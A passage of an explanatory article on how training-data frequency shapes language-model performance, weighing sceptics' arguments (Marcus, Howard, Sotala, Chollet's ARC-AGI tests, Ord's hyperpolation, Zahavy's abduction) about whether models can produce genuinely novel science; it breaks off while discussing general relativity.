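# What training-frequency effects imply for AI novelty, scientific discovery and forecasts of general AI

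## Frequency effects and the question they raise

In AI research, a frequency effect is a difference in a language model's performance that depends on how often an item, task or answer appeared in the model's training text. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. For example, a model that sorts words well into alphabetical order may make many more mistakes sorting them into reverse alphabetical order, although only the direction differs.

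Frequency effects matter beyond word lists because some researchers infer from them that language models must fail on problems that are new to everybody, and scientists work on such problems every day. Others think this conclusion doesn't follow. The dispute affects how far anyone should rely on a model in a rare emergency, and when to expect general AI (or AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. A forecast of when general AI will arrive is called a timeline, and it is most informative as a probability distribution over years. Forecasters define general AI differently, so their dates are often hard to compare.

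### How a language model learns

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, mostly from the Internet, and at each position the model assigns probabilities to possible next words (strictly, next tokens, which may be only parts of words). After "I wrote a", a good model gives "letter" a high probability and "waffle" a low one. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the word that actually came next would get a higher probability next time. Internet text contains sums followed by their answers and articles followed by their summaries, so predicting it also gives the model practice at arithmetic and summarising. The training distribution is the range of cases in the data and their relative frequencies.

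In reasoning training, which comes later, the model attempts problems, writing out intermediate steps before it answers, and the software reinforces the attempts that succeed. This works best on checkable tasks, which have a quick and reliable test of whether the result is right. Examples are writing code that comes with tests and writing a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. An open-ended task, such as choosing a research question, has no such test, so the software has much less to reward.

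### Item, task and answer

Most of what follows draws on *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, a paper by McCoy, Yao and colleagues that circulated in 2023 and appeared in a journal in October 2024. They argue that the statistics of Internet text will influence a system trained to predict it, even on tasks where those statistics should be irrelevant. This can happen in three places.

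An item effect comes from how common the particular thing in a question is. A model should be more likely to give the right birthday for a film star than for a minor politician, because a birthday can't be worked out from a name and famous people's birthdays appear far more often in training data. A task effect comes from how common the kind of task is. Sorting into alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in Internet text as sorting into reverse alphabetical order, by the paper's estimate, and all five models in the study were better at it. An answer effect comes from how common the correct output is. When the models counted the words in a list, their accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, even though a list of 30 words is no easier to count than a list of 29. People write multiples of ten far more often than the numbers on either side.

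The answer effect is the odd one, because these questions have only one right answer and its popularity should not come into it. McCoy and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the question. The first factor on the right measures how well the question fits that answer, and the second measures how common the answer is as text, regardless of the question. In a puzzle with one solution, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second doesn't affect which answer is most probable. But a trained network's estimate of the first factor is never that exact. Several answers keep some probability, so a common wrong sentence can end up more probable than a right one that people rarely write. The less training the model has had on the task, the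 noisier its estimate and the more it favors common text.

### The two studies by McCoy and colleagues

The first study began in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the 2024 journal version added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Most of its eleven tasks can be solved with a simple rule that works equally well for any words. Its best-known test uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online because forum users use it to hide spoilers.

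To vary how likely the answer was while keeping the task the same, the team enciphered three sets of sentences. The first came from a news site ("Are they now building a bridge of their own?"). Software made the second by replacing some words with unlikely ones that still fit grammatically, and the third by shuffling the second into nonsense. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the least likely. Its errors fit the Bayesian account fairly well. When the original sentence described names that "were chanted", GPT-4 wrote that they "were changed". It once decoded a sentence about a professor, enciphered with a shift of 10, as Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

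The team tried every shift from 1 to 25. GPT-4 got at least half the messages right at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large sample of web text, and fewer than 3% at any other shift, including 2. It is hard to explain this pattern without frequency. Acronyms showed a similar but weaker effect, with all five models doing much better at joining the first letters of a list of words than the second letters.

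Comparisons like these cannot fully rule out the possibility that rare tasks are harder in some unnoticed way. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) addresses this experimentally by planting examples of a task in the training text at a chosen frequency and training models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones did not. So frequency itself matters, and how often a task must appear for a model to learn it depends on the model's size.

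McCoy and colleagues argue that some cases are harder than others for a language model, but they explicitly say they are not claiming that models cannot do the hard ones. When they prompted GPT-4 to work through the ciphers step by step, its accuracy rose, but the gaps between easier and harder cases remained.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (October 2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested the preview version of OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason. It performed much better than earlier models, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the correct answer was. On shift ciphers, o1-preview decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable. The effect of task frequency had almost vanished by comparison. On acronyms, the model scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with the less common second letters, where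 earlier models' accuracy had dropped sharply.

A score that close to perfect can hide a difference, so the team made two of the tests harder. When every word in a sorting list began with the letter *i*, so that the model had to compare later letters, o1-preview did substantially better in alphabetical than in reverse order. With ciphers, it did about equally well on shifts of 13 and 12 when the hidden sentence was a likely one, but better on 13, the more common shift, when the sentence was unlikely. The model also used far more "thinking tokens", which make up its hidden working, on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where it got both versions right. On the other three tasks, it used about the same number for common and rare versions. Reasoning training had thus removed much of the task effect at ordinary difficulty, but the answer effect was still plainly visible.

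### What later models show

Both studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, which are now several generations old. Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the cipher, sorting and acronym tests on the reasoning models of 2026. Related measurements exist, but their results are mixed.

The nearest relative is a cipher test. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did much better than the company's larger GPT-4o, especially on Atbash, a cipher that swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, and that is rarer in training text than the shift cipher. It still trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no comparable reasoning training, so that training is evidently not the only way to get good at rare ciphers. Programming shows a starker task effect and also a way round it. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*,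 found that problems which the best models solved every time in Python fell to between 0 and 11% in deliberately obscure languages, while Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave GPT-5.4 files to edit and unlimited test runs and saw it solve 99.7% in four of them. (Obscure languages are also hard by design, so not all of the first gap comes from frequency.)

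Riddles illustrate answer effects. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because his horse is called Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took thirty such riddles and removed the trick from each, so that the cowboy now leaves on Monday and there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. People averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions, so the altered riddles were not simply harder. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the worse it tended to do on the altered version. But the researchers ran every model without its thinking mode, so the result is little evidence of what reasoning training can fix. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also an exception, as it usually detected that the trick was gone.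 *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports a similar but smaller effect, with near-perfect scores on classic probability puzzles and an average drop of more than 20% when the same puzzles were disguised.

The evidence for items is better, and some of it covers thinking. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using page views as a rough proxy for frequency. It distinguished facts a model has stored, meaning it can complete them in their original context, from facts it can produce when asked a plain question. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular. The gap in recall was larger. Without thinking, the model produced 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking cut that gap from about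 21 percentage points to 12.5.

The results are worse for a small model. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports that thinking raised the share of facts that Gemma-4-12B knew in English from 10.0% to 11.7%, and about three quarters stayed unknown. The two results are compatible because thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored, and a small model has stored far fewer. Calderon and colleagues found that in reasoning models, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not produce directly, and at most a fifth of those it had not stored.

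### Two kinds of new result

What frequency effects imply about novelty depends on what counts as new. One kind of novelty is recombination, in which existing ideas are combined to produce a new result. The coding agents just mentioned are a small example. When given problems to solve in Brainfuck, a language of eight single-character commands, the strongest agents often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck program. Python and the idea of a program that writes programs are both familiar, but the agents used them for a language in which they solved only about a third of the problems when they had to write it directly.

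Conceptual invention is a new result that needs a concept or premise absent from earlier work. Special relativity is a standard candidate, since it made simultaneity depend on the observer, where earlier physics had assumed one time for everybody. Even here the distinction is not sharp, because Lorentz had already published the central equations and Poincaré had already questioned absolute simultaneity, so a determined critic could call the theory a recombination. The distinction is still useful because training gives a model plenty of practice with each part of a rare combination of common parts, but none with a concept missing from the training data.

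### From rare to absent

Every measurement so far compares cases that occurred often in training with cases that occurred rarely. Sceptics who infer a ceiling from these measurements extrapolate the trend to cases that never occurred, and it is not obvious that the trend holds there. The logarithmic scale generally used for word frequencies does not include zero.

The extension is fairly safe for isolated facts, since the model can only guess or look up a birthday that appears nowhere in its training text. It is less simple for tasks, because a task's frequency depends on whether one counts the whole task or its parts. The journal version of the first study included variants of Pig Latin, the children's code that turns "frog" into "ogfray". The variants differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. McCoy and colleagues found the "-way" variant 68 times in a large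 public collection of text and the "-say" variant nowhere. For four of the five models, accuracy at writing the code showed a statistically significant increase with these counts. But the "-say" variant treats most words exactly as the others do and differs by a single letter on the rest, so its parts are common even though the whole task has a frequency of zero.

The cipher results differ in a similar way. GPT-4's accuracy collapsed on almost every shift except three familiar ones, which looks as if it had learned particular cases and little else. Claude 3 also peaked at 13 but did well on some rare shifts, and the researchers took this as a sign of a more general decoding method. A model that has learned only particular cases will fail on a shift that no one has ever used, whereas a general method may still work, with more errors. Both produce lower accuracy on rare shifts than on common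 ones, so the gap alone does not show which of them a model is using. Can we then infer anything from the gap about a case that never occurred?

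## The argument that frequency dependence sets a ceiling

Sceptics about language models think that we can. In their view, the gap between common and rare cases reveals what kind of system a language model is, and a system of that kind will fail on problems nobody has met before. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. A model's performance on a task follows how often the task occurred in its training text.
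2. This dependence survives larger models and reasoning training.
3. A problem that is new to everybody has a training frequency near zero.
4. So models fail on new problems.
5. Scientific research and emergencies consist largely of new problems.
6. So present methods will not produce general AI.

Most sceptics rely on only some of these steps, and they come to them from different evidence.

### What would support each step

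To show that performance follows frequency, researchers need experiments that vary how common a task is but not how difficult it is. The cipher tests and the experiment with planted tasks come close to this, so the claim is fairly well supported. It is less clear that the dependence survives better training. Showing that would require running the same test on several generations of models, with questions hard enough that no model scores near 100%. The comparison with o1-preview was a start, but the result was mixed, since the task effect almost vanished while the answer effect stayed large.

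Anyone with access to the training text can check whether a problem appears in it, but they must first decide whether to search for the whole problem or its parts. To show that models fail on new problems, testers need problems written after the model's training ended. Ordinary people should be able to solve these problems, since otherwise a failure might only mean that the problems were hard.

Testing the claim about research and emergencies would take a different kind of study, one that samples real discoveries and accidents and estimates how much of each had no precedent. Sceptics usually treat the answer as obvious. Finally, to support the conclusion about general AI, sceptics would need to show that failures persist when developers add memory, tools and new kinds of training. They would also need to fix the meaning of "present methods", because otherwise they could attribute any later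 success to a new method.

### Marcus and the edge of the training data

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a similar argument since 1998. In his 2025 article *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he restates his view that neural networks can generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. This claim about a boundary differs from a claim about frequency, because a network could handle common and rare cases equally well inside its training distribution and still fail just beyond it.

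Marcus's classic example uses the identity function, which returns whatever number goes in. He took a small network with four input units and four output units, one for each digit of a binary number, and trained it to copy, so that given 1010 it should produce 1010. All the training numbers were even, so they all ended in 0. He then gave the network 1111. People who see the same examples generally answer 1111, but the network tended to answer 1110.

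The reason lies in how training changes the connections between units. The change in a connection's strength is

Δw = η × δ × x

where x is the activity of the unit that sends the signal, δ is the error signal at the unit that receives it, and η is a constant that sets the speed of learning. The last input was always 0, so x was 0 and the connections leading out of that unit never changed. The correct value of the last output was also always 0, so every adjustment pushed that unit towards staying off. Learning to copy the other three digits did nothing to correct this, because each output unit has its own incoming connections.

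In one respect this is better evidence for the sceptics than any comparison of common and rare cases, because a final 1 never appeared in training. But the failure depends on the network's design. Today's language models use the same connections at every position in a text, so what they learn about copying a 1 in one place can carry over to another.

In 2025 Marcus cited newer evidence from researchers at Apple, who had tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Claude solved it with seven discs less than 80% of the time and almost never with eight. Giving the models the algorithm did not help. Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight discs, but argues that general AI ought to combine human adaptability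 with the reliability of a computer.

The Hanoi result doesn't fit an argument about frequency well because, as Marcus himself points out, the web is full of code that solves this puzzle. The main change from seven discs to eight is that the shortest solution grows from 127 moves to 255 (2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs). But length doesn't explain everything. If each move carried the same chance of error, a model that solved seven discs 80% of the time should solve eight about 64% of the time, and Claude did far worse than that. The models had trouble carrying out a long procedure, but the experiment gives little reason to blame rarity for it. Readers of the article also reported that other models had solved eight and nine discs for them, in one case with code.

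### Retrieval and recombination

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, describes what language models do with planning problems as approximate retrieval, meaning that a model assembles something that resembles the plans in its training text rather than searching for a sequence of actions that works. One way to test this is to rename the objects and actions in a familiar problem. The logic stays the same, so a conventional planning program does just as well, but a system that relies on resemblance should do worse. When Kambhampati's group did this with simple block-stacking problems, language models' scores dropped sharply.

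However, he doesn't go as far as claiming a ceiling. He told Marcus that failing to learn any single algorithm reliably does not rule out using these models, and that reasoning models learn to approximate the steps of an algorithm over longer and longer stretches. If those stretches keep getting longer, the approximation may be good enough for a lot of work.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai and an early developer of language models, conceded more in a podcast interview released in March 2026, saying that models are quite good at creativity that combines remembered things in new ways. He added that human writing is so vast that nobody yet knows how far such combinations can go. But he thinks models do badly once they leave the training distribution, and he compares them to a curve drawn through points on a graph. The curve is a sensible guide between the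 points, but beyond the last one it may go in any direction.

Howard's main example is a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Anthropic had Claude write one in another language, Rust, without access to the source code of existing compilers, and presented the result as independent work. Howard objected that the training text already contained both Rust and the existing compilers many times over, so Claude was converting familiar material into another familiar style. He also recounted a conversation with Chris Lattner, the creator of the widely used compiler project LLVM. Claude's compiler contained a design choice of Lattner's that he now considers a mistake and that other compiler writers avoid.

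Howard's other evidence comes from his own research, where he says a model often goes from very clever to missing basic facts as soon as he tries something nobody has done before. His account is worth taking seriously because he uses models heavily (they type about 90% of his new code), but it isn't a controlled test. Missing context could cause the same lapses, because someone at the edge of a field knows many things about the problem that nobody has told the model.

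If Howard is right about recombination, the inference from "new" to "failure" holds only for problems whose solutions can't be put together from existing parts. The argument then works only if research consists largely of conceptual invention, which is much harder to establish than the claim that research deals with new problems.

### Sotala's surprising failures

Failures on tasks that look easy provide a different kind of evidence. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (April 2025), the writer and researcher Kaj Sotala collected mistakes that seemed strange given what else the models could do. He asked for the fewest moves needed to rearrange six pieces on a three-by-three grid. Several leading models made illegal moves, and GPT-4.5 described its 30-move answer as carefully optimised, though 15 moves are enough. o1 kept losing at noughts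 and crosses to the same trick. When Sotala was writing a story about federal agents investigating a haunted hospital, Claude suggested that the agents pose as health inspectors, although they had the legal authority to enter.

Sotala thinks models make these mistakes because they apply a stock pattern without checking whether it fits. He agrees that developers could easily train away any one of the mistakes, but he worries that so much other training had not already prevented them. He infers that such models would also fail at the novelty general AI has to deal with, so he said in advance that later models' success on his examples would not change his mind. That is reasonable, since developers could train on the published examples, but it means that only fresh tests can show whether he is right.

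Claude's later success on the sliding puzzle complicates Sotala's reading. When he first asked how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude named a suitable search algorithm. When he then gave it the same puzzle, it wrote a program and found the 15-move solution. So Claude already had the knowledge it needed but had not recognised that it applied. Commenters soon reported that o1, o3 and o4-mini could solve the puzzle without this help. After the discussion, Sotala lowered his confidence that reasoning models would not change the overall picture from about 70% to at most 30%. He had realised that a model could learn general habits, such as checking whether anything it had written contradicted what came before.

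### Frequency of what?

All of these versions have to get from rare cases to cases that never occurred. A simple formula brings out what this step assumes. Suppose that, for tasks of equal difficulty, a model's accuracy depends on the training frequency f as follows:

accuracy = c + (1 − c) × f / (f + k)

When f is very large, accuracy approaches 100%. The constant k determines how common a task must be before the model does well on it. When f is zero, the second term disappears, so c is the model's accuracy on tasks it has never seen. Frequency affects accuracy whenever c is below 1, but the sceptics' conclusion requires c to be close to zero.

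Measurements on rare tasks give different estimates of c. GPT-4's failure at most cipher shifts suggests a c near zero, while o1-preview's almost perfect score on the rarer acronym task suggests a c near 1. Both estimates are extrapolations, since these tasks were rare rather than absent, but c evidently depends on the task and the model.

As with the variants of Pig Latin, the value of f depends on whether it counts wholes or parts. If f counts whole problems, it is zero for every unproved theorem, but also for most long messages that people send to a chatbot. Models answer many of those messages well, so a frequency of zero for the whole can't be enough to cause failure. If f counts parts, a problem that nobody has seen may consist entirely of common ones. Suppose a model gets each familiar step right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete a new problem of 10 steps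 about 90% of the time and one of 100 steps about 37% of the time. It does worse on the longer problem because there are more steps to get wrong, and a way of catching mistakes would help.

A sceptic can answer that somebody still has to see which parts to combine, and that a model may have no practice in doing so. Sotala's sliding puzzle is a small example. But it also shows that choosing a method is itself a skill, and later models became better at it, so this difficulty is hard to treat as a fixed limit.

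### Chollet and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, has done the most to replace this extrapolation with direct tests. He distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. Developers can make a system good at almost any task by giving it enough examples, so a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet wants to measure how efficiently a system learns tasks it has never seen. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, therefore defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

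The first two ARC-AGI tests consist of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For years, low scores on the first test supported the sceptics. According to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024), scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but Chollet still saw in it an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had lacked.

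He and his colleagues have since applied the ceiling only to models that answer without reasoning. In March 2026 they argued that these models are limited to memorised patterns and interpolation between them, and that even the latest ones do poorly on the first test. They hold that models get past this limit by reasoning when they answer.

AI systems reached high scores on the second test sooner than on the first. The best score in the 2025 competition, which limits entrants' computing power, was 24% (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), although people had been able to solve every task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026 and that the best reached 91.25%.

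ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, uses small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. At launch every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

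| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-6's near-perfect score depends on the test set-up. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, so much of the shortfall with the standard software probably came from losing its earlier reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol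 beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet had earlier called general settings fair if they are available to all of a company's customers, but not software built for the benchmark.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that models fail whenever a problem is new. The scored games were kept private, and ordinary people could solve them. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. But a new game can still be of a familiar type. ARC Prize had published 25 sample games, and Chollet had expected scores to climb quickly once companies targeted the test. Success on one type of puzzle can also carry over very little to another, since Inkling 2 Small does very well on the first test but scores almost nothing on the third. ARC Prize also does not call Astra general AI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals,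 unlike much of the real world.

### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

Sceptics' predictions have been most accurate about pretraining alone and open-ended work, and least accurate about new tasks with a clear measure of success. Chollet long doubted that larger pretraining runs would solve his first test, and that doubt has held up well. But in February 2026 he expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about a year, and it lasted about six months from its launch. ARC Prize had also wrongly expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won. Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he predicted and moved his forecast of general AI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

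Sotala correctly expected scores to keep rising in mathematics, programming and logic, where developers can generate and check examples automatically. He also expected few novel results, which has not held in mathematics. Pixel Magazine reports, for example, that GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 open problems in a benchmark of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with proofs checked in Lean. It is still unclear whether Sotala's doubts about work outside such domains are justified. He had said he would reconsider if scaling began to improve generalisation at its earlier pace again. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 looks like such an improvement, although outsiders can't tell how much of it came from scale.

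In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) thought Astra looked impressive and noted several reports that it was a genuine advance, though he called this first reaction very tentative. The model wrote a compact notation for the objects and rules of each game as it played, and Marcus took this as vindication of his long campaign for AI that builds symbolic models of the world. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten tasks, and in September 2026 he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them.

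## The argument that inventing concepts is the missing step

A narrower sceptical view is that models can solve new problems when the necessary ideas already exist, but can't form new ideas. This is consistent with the high scores on ARC-AGI-3. Howard came close to this view when he said that models are good at combining remembered things. It is harder to refute than a claim about all new problems, because solving a puzzle doesn't show whether the solver needed a new concept.

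The philosopher Toby Ord gave the view a geometrical form in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024). Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued for it from the history of physics in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). Zahavy makes the stronger claim.

### Hyperpolation

Suppose someone has measured the height of the ground at several places along a straight road. Estimating the height between two of those places is interpolation, and estimating it further along the road is extrapolation. Ord uses the term hyperpolation for estimating the height somewhere off the road.

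His definitions use weighted sums of the data points, x = Σ αᵢxᵢ, in which the weights αᵢ add up to 1. A new point is a case of interpolation if some such sum equals it without negative weights, extrapolation if the only sums that equal it have a negative weight, and hyperpolation if no such sum equals it. With measurements at (0, 0) and (10, 0), the point (4, 0) is interpolation, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and (15, 0) is extrapolation, with weights −0.5 and 1.5. The point (4, 3) is hyperpolation, because every sum has 0 as its second coordinate.

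It may seem impossible to estimate anything off the road from data on it. Ord's main counterexample is a curve that scientists have observed very precisely:

f(x) = cos √(x² + 400)

All the observations lie on the line y = −20. Since 400 is the square of −20, the scientists might suspect that the constant is really y²:

f(x, y) = cos √(x² + y²) = cos r

Here r is the distance from the point (0, 0). The surface is a circular ripple, like the one a stone makes in a pool, and the original curve is the ripple's shape along a straight line. The formula for the whole surface is simpler than the formula for the slice, because it doesn't contain the unexplained 400. Ord thinks this simplicity makes hyperpolation feasible, since very many complicated surfaces fit a given slice but few simple ones do. It also helps that, although y never changes in the data, r takes every value from 20 upwards.

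Other surfaces fit the same data perfectly and disagree elsewhere, for instance at the point (15, 0):

| Surface | Formula | Height at (15, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| The curve repeated unchanged for every y | cos √(x² + 400) | 0.99 |
| Ripple centred on (0, 0) | cos √(x² + y²) | −0.76 |
| Ripple centred on (0, −40) | cos √(x² + (y + 40)²) | 0.30 |

Ord concedes that infinitely many surfaces fit and that the data alone don't determine which is right. But infinitely many curves also pass through any set of points on a graph, and people still interpolate, usually by preferring smooth or simple curves. He describes all three kinds of estimate as applications of Bayes' rule, with possible functions in place of possible answers. Having many possible extensions is therefore not a problem specific to hyperpolation. A good reasoner also doesn't have to pick only one. *GEAR* (2025), a proposal for testing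 how models form hypotheses, treats offering several well-supported explanations as a success.

### From surfaces to ideas

Ord suggests that creative work has the same structure. A parody of Oscar Wilde resembles extrapolation because it exaggerates a style that readers already know. Quantum mechanics and non-Euclidean geometry opened directions that earlier science did not contain. Ord thinks machine-learning models lack this deeper creativity because they are weak at hyperpolation. His evidence in 2024 was that general-purpose models had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science. Models have since produced such results, including GPT-6 Astra's solutions to two Erdős problems, but people still dispute whether the mathematical proofs of 2026 required new concepts.

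The geometry is hard to apply literally to ideas. In a space of n dimensions, weighted sums of n + 1 points can reach everywhere, unless the points all lie in a space of fewer dimensions. A language model is trained on far more pieces of text than it has dimensions, so by the strict definition it would almost never need to hyperpolate. Ord also considers a version for curved surfaces, on which real data tend to lie. This avoids the difficulty, but nobody knows how to define such a surface for scientific ideas or check whether quantum mechanics lay outside it.

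Two of Ord's examples weaken the case for a permanent limit. He remarks that one could explain Darwin's theory of evolution using only words from the King James Bible. So a concept can be new even if every word in its description is old, and a model that writes text can write that description. His other example is evolution, which produced wings and eyes by changing letters in DNA and testing the results in the environment. Ord thinks it is fairly easy to specify something radically new in a code like DNA, but hard to find out whether it is any good. He says people often have the same trouble and have to try an idea out.

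His other example is software that turns a photograph into a few seconds of video. This is hyperpolation, because a single photograph contains no information along the time dimension. The software does it well because developers trained it on films, which contain countless examples of what follows a given frame. Hyperpolation from the photograph may therefore be interpolation from the training data. Perhaps a model could learn to introduce new scientific concepts in a similar way, from the many recorded cases of people doing so, although there are far fewer of those than there are frames of film.

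### How much the examples prove

The ripple example is convenient because x and y are both lengths, so it is natural to add their squares and get a distance. If the second variable had been temperature, the scientists would have had no reason to expect x² + y². They also knew which dimension was missing, whereas a scientist facing an unexplained result usually has to work that out. Once they had guessed that height depends only on r, estimating it at r = 15 from data with r ≥ 20 was ordinary extrapolation. The creative step was choosing r, and Ord's definition doesn't explain how anyone does that.

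In an online discussion of Ord's paper, one reader objected that interpolation works for any set of points, while Ord shows hyperpolation working only for slices of simpler shapes. Another offered a general method, repeating the curve unchanged, but admitted that it was boring. A third was surprised that Ord had left out analytic continuation, which extends a function from the ordinary number line to the complex plane. For functions that have a power series, this extension is unique. A step into a new dimension can therefore have exactly one right answer, but a mathematician gets it by following a rule, so analytic continuation is a poor model of creativity. It also doesn't yield the ripple, since for Ord's curve it gives cos √((x + iy)² + 400), which takes complex values at most points.

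People find hyperpolation hard too. Ord showed his curve to two colleagues. The one who did better quickly saw a circular pattern of ridges but proposed cos(x² + y²), without the square root. The rings of that surface get closer together further out, so it doesn't fit the data. *Why Can't AI Tell Jokes?*, a popular defence of Ord's idea, accordingly treats the difference between people and AI as one of degree. It reports that the leading models were superb at parody and dreadful at original jokes, and concludes that they hyperpolate badly but face no fundamental barrier.

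### Zahavy and the jump to new axioms

Ord connects hyperpolation with abduction, or inference to an explanation, and Zahavy builds his whole argument on it. He takes the term from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who classified inferences by what the reasoner starts with and what is missing. In programming terms, a rule is a function, a case is its input and a result is its output. Ord's example of broken glass on a tiled floor shows the three arrangements:

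| Inference | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule + case | Result | Glasses shatter on tiles, and one has just fallen, so there will be shards. |
| Induction | Cases + results | Rule | Every glass that fell on tiles shattered, so glasses shatter on tiles. |
| Abduction | Rule + result | Case | Glasses shatter on tiles, and there are shards, so a glass probably fell. |

Of deduction, induction and abduction, only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but lack the kind of abduction that science needs.

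He places it in a cycle that Einstein sketched in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) dates the letter to 1952 and explains that, in this cycle, scientists begin with experience and reach axioms, the basic principles of a theory, by an intuitive jump, because no logical path leads between them. They then deduce consequences from the axioms and compare these with experience.

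Inferring from shards that a glass fell is hardly such a jump, since everybody knows the rule. Zahavy's definition also allows abduction to produce a new rule, and his argument depends on this. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he grants that models can choose the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient, and denies only that they can invent a cause for which no description exists. He also regards the ARC-AGI puzzles as tests of abduction, since they provide too few examples for statistics and no instructions. The best models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, so by his own account they already make one kind of abductive leap.

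### Why the data did not point to general relativity

Zahavy's central case is Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity. In Newton's physics, a body has an inertial mass mᵢ, which measures its resistance to acceleration, and a gravitational mass m_g, which measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. For a falling body,

mᵢ × a = m_g × g

If the two masses are equal, they cancel, and everything falls with the same acceleration g. Experiments confirmed the equality to about one part in a thousand in Newton's time, and later to one part in a billion. Newton's theory used the equality without explaining it.

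In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling off a roof would feel no gravity. Conversely, a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see objects drop to the floor at the same rate, whatever they were made of. Einstein concluded that uniform acceleration and gravity have the same effects within a small region. This is the equivalence principle, one of the foundations of general relativity.

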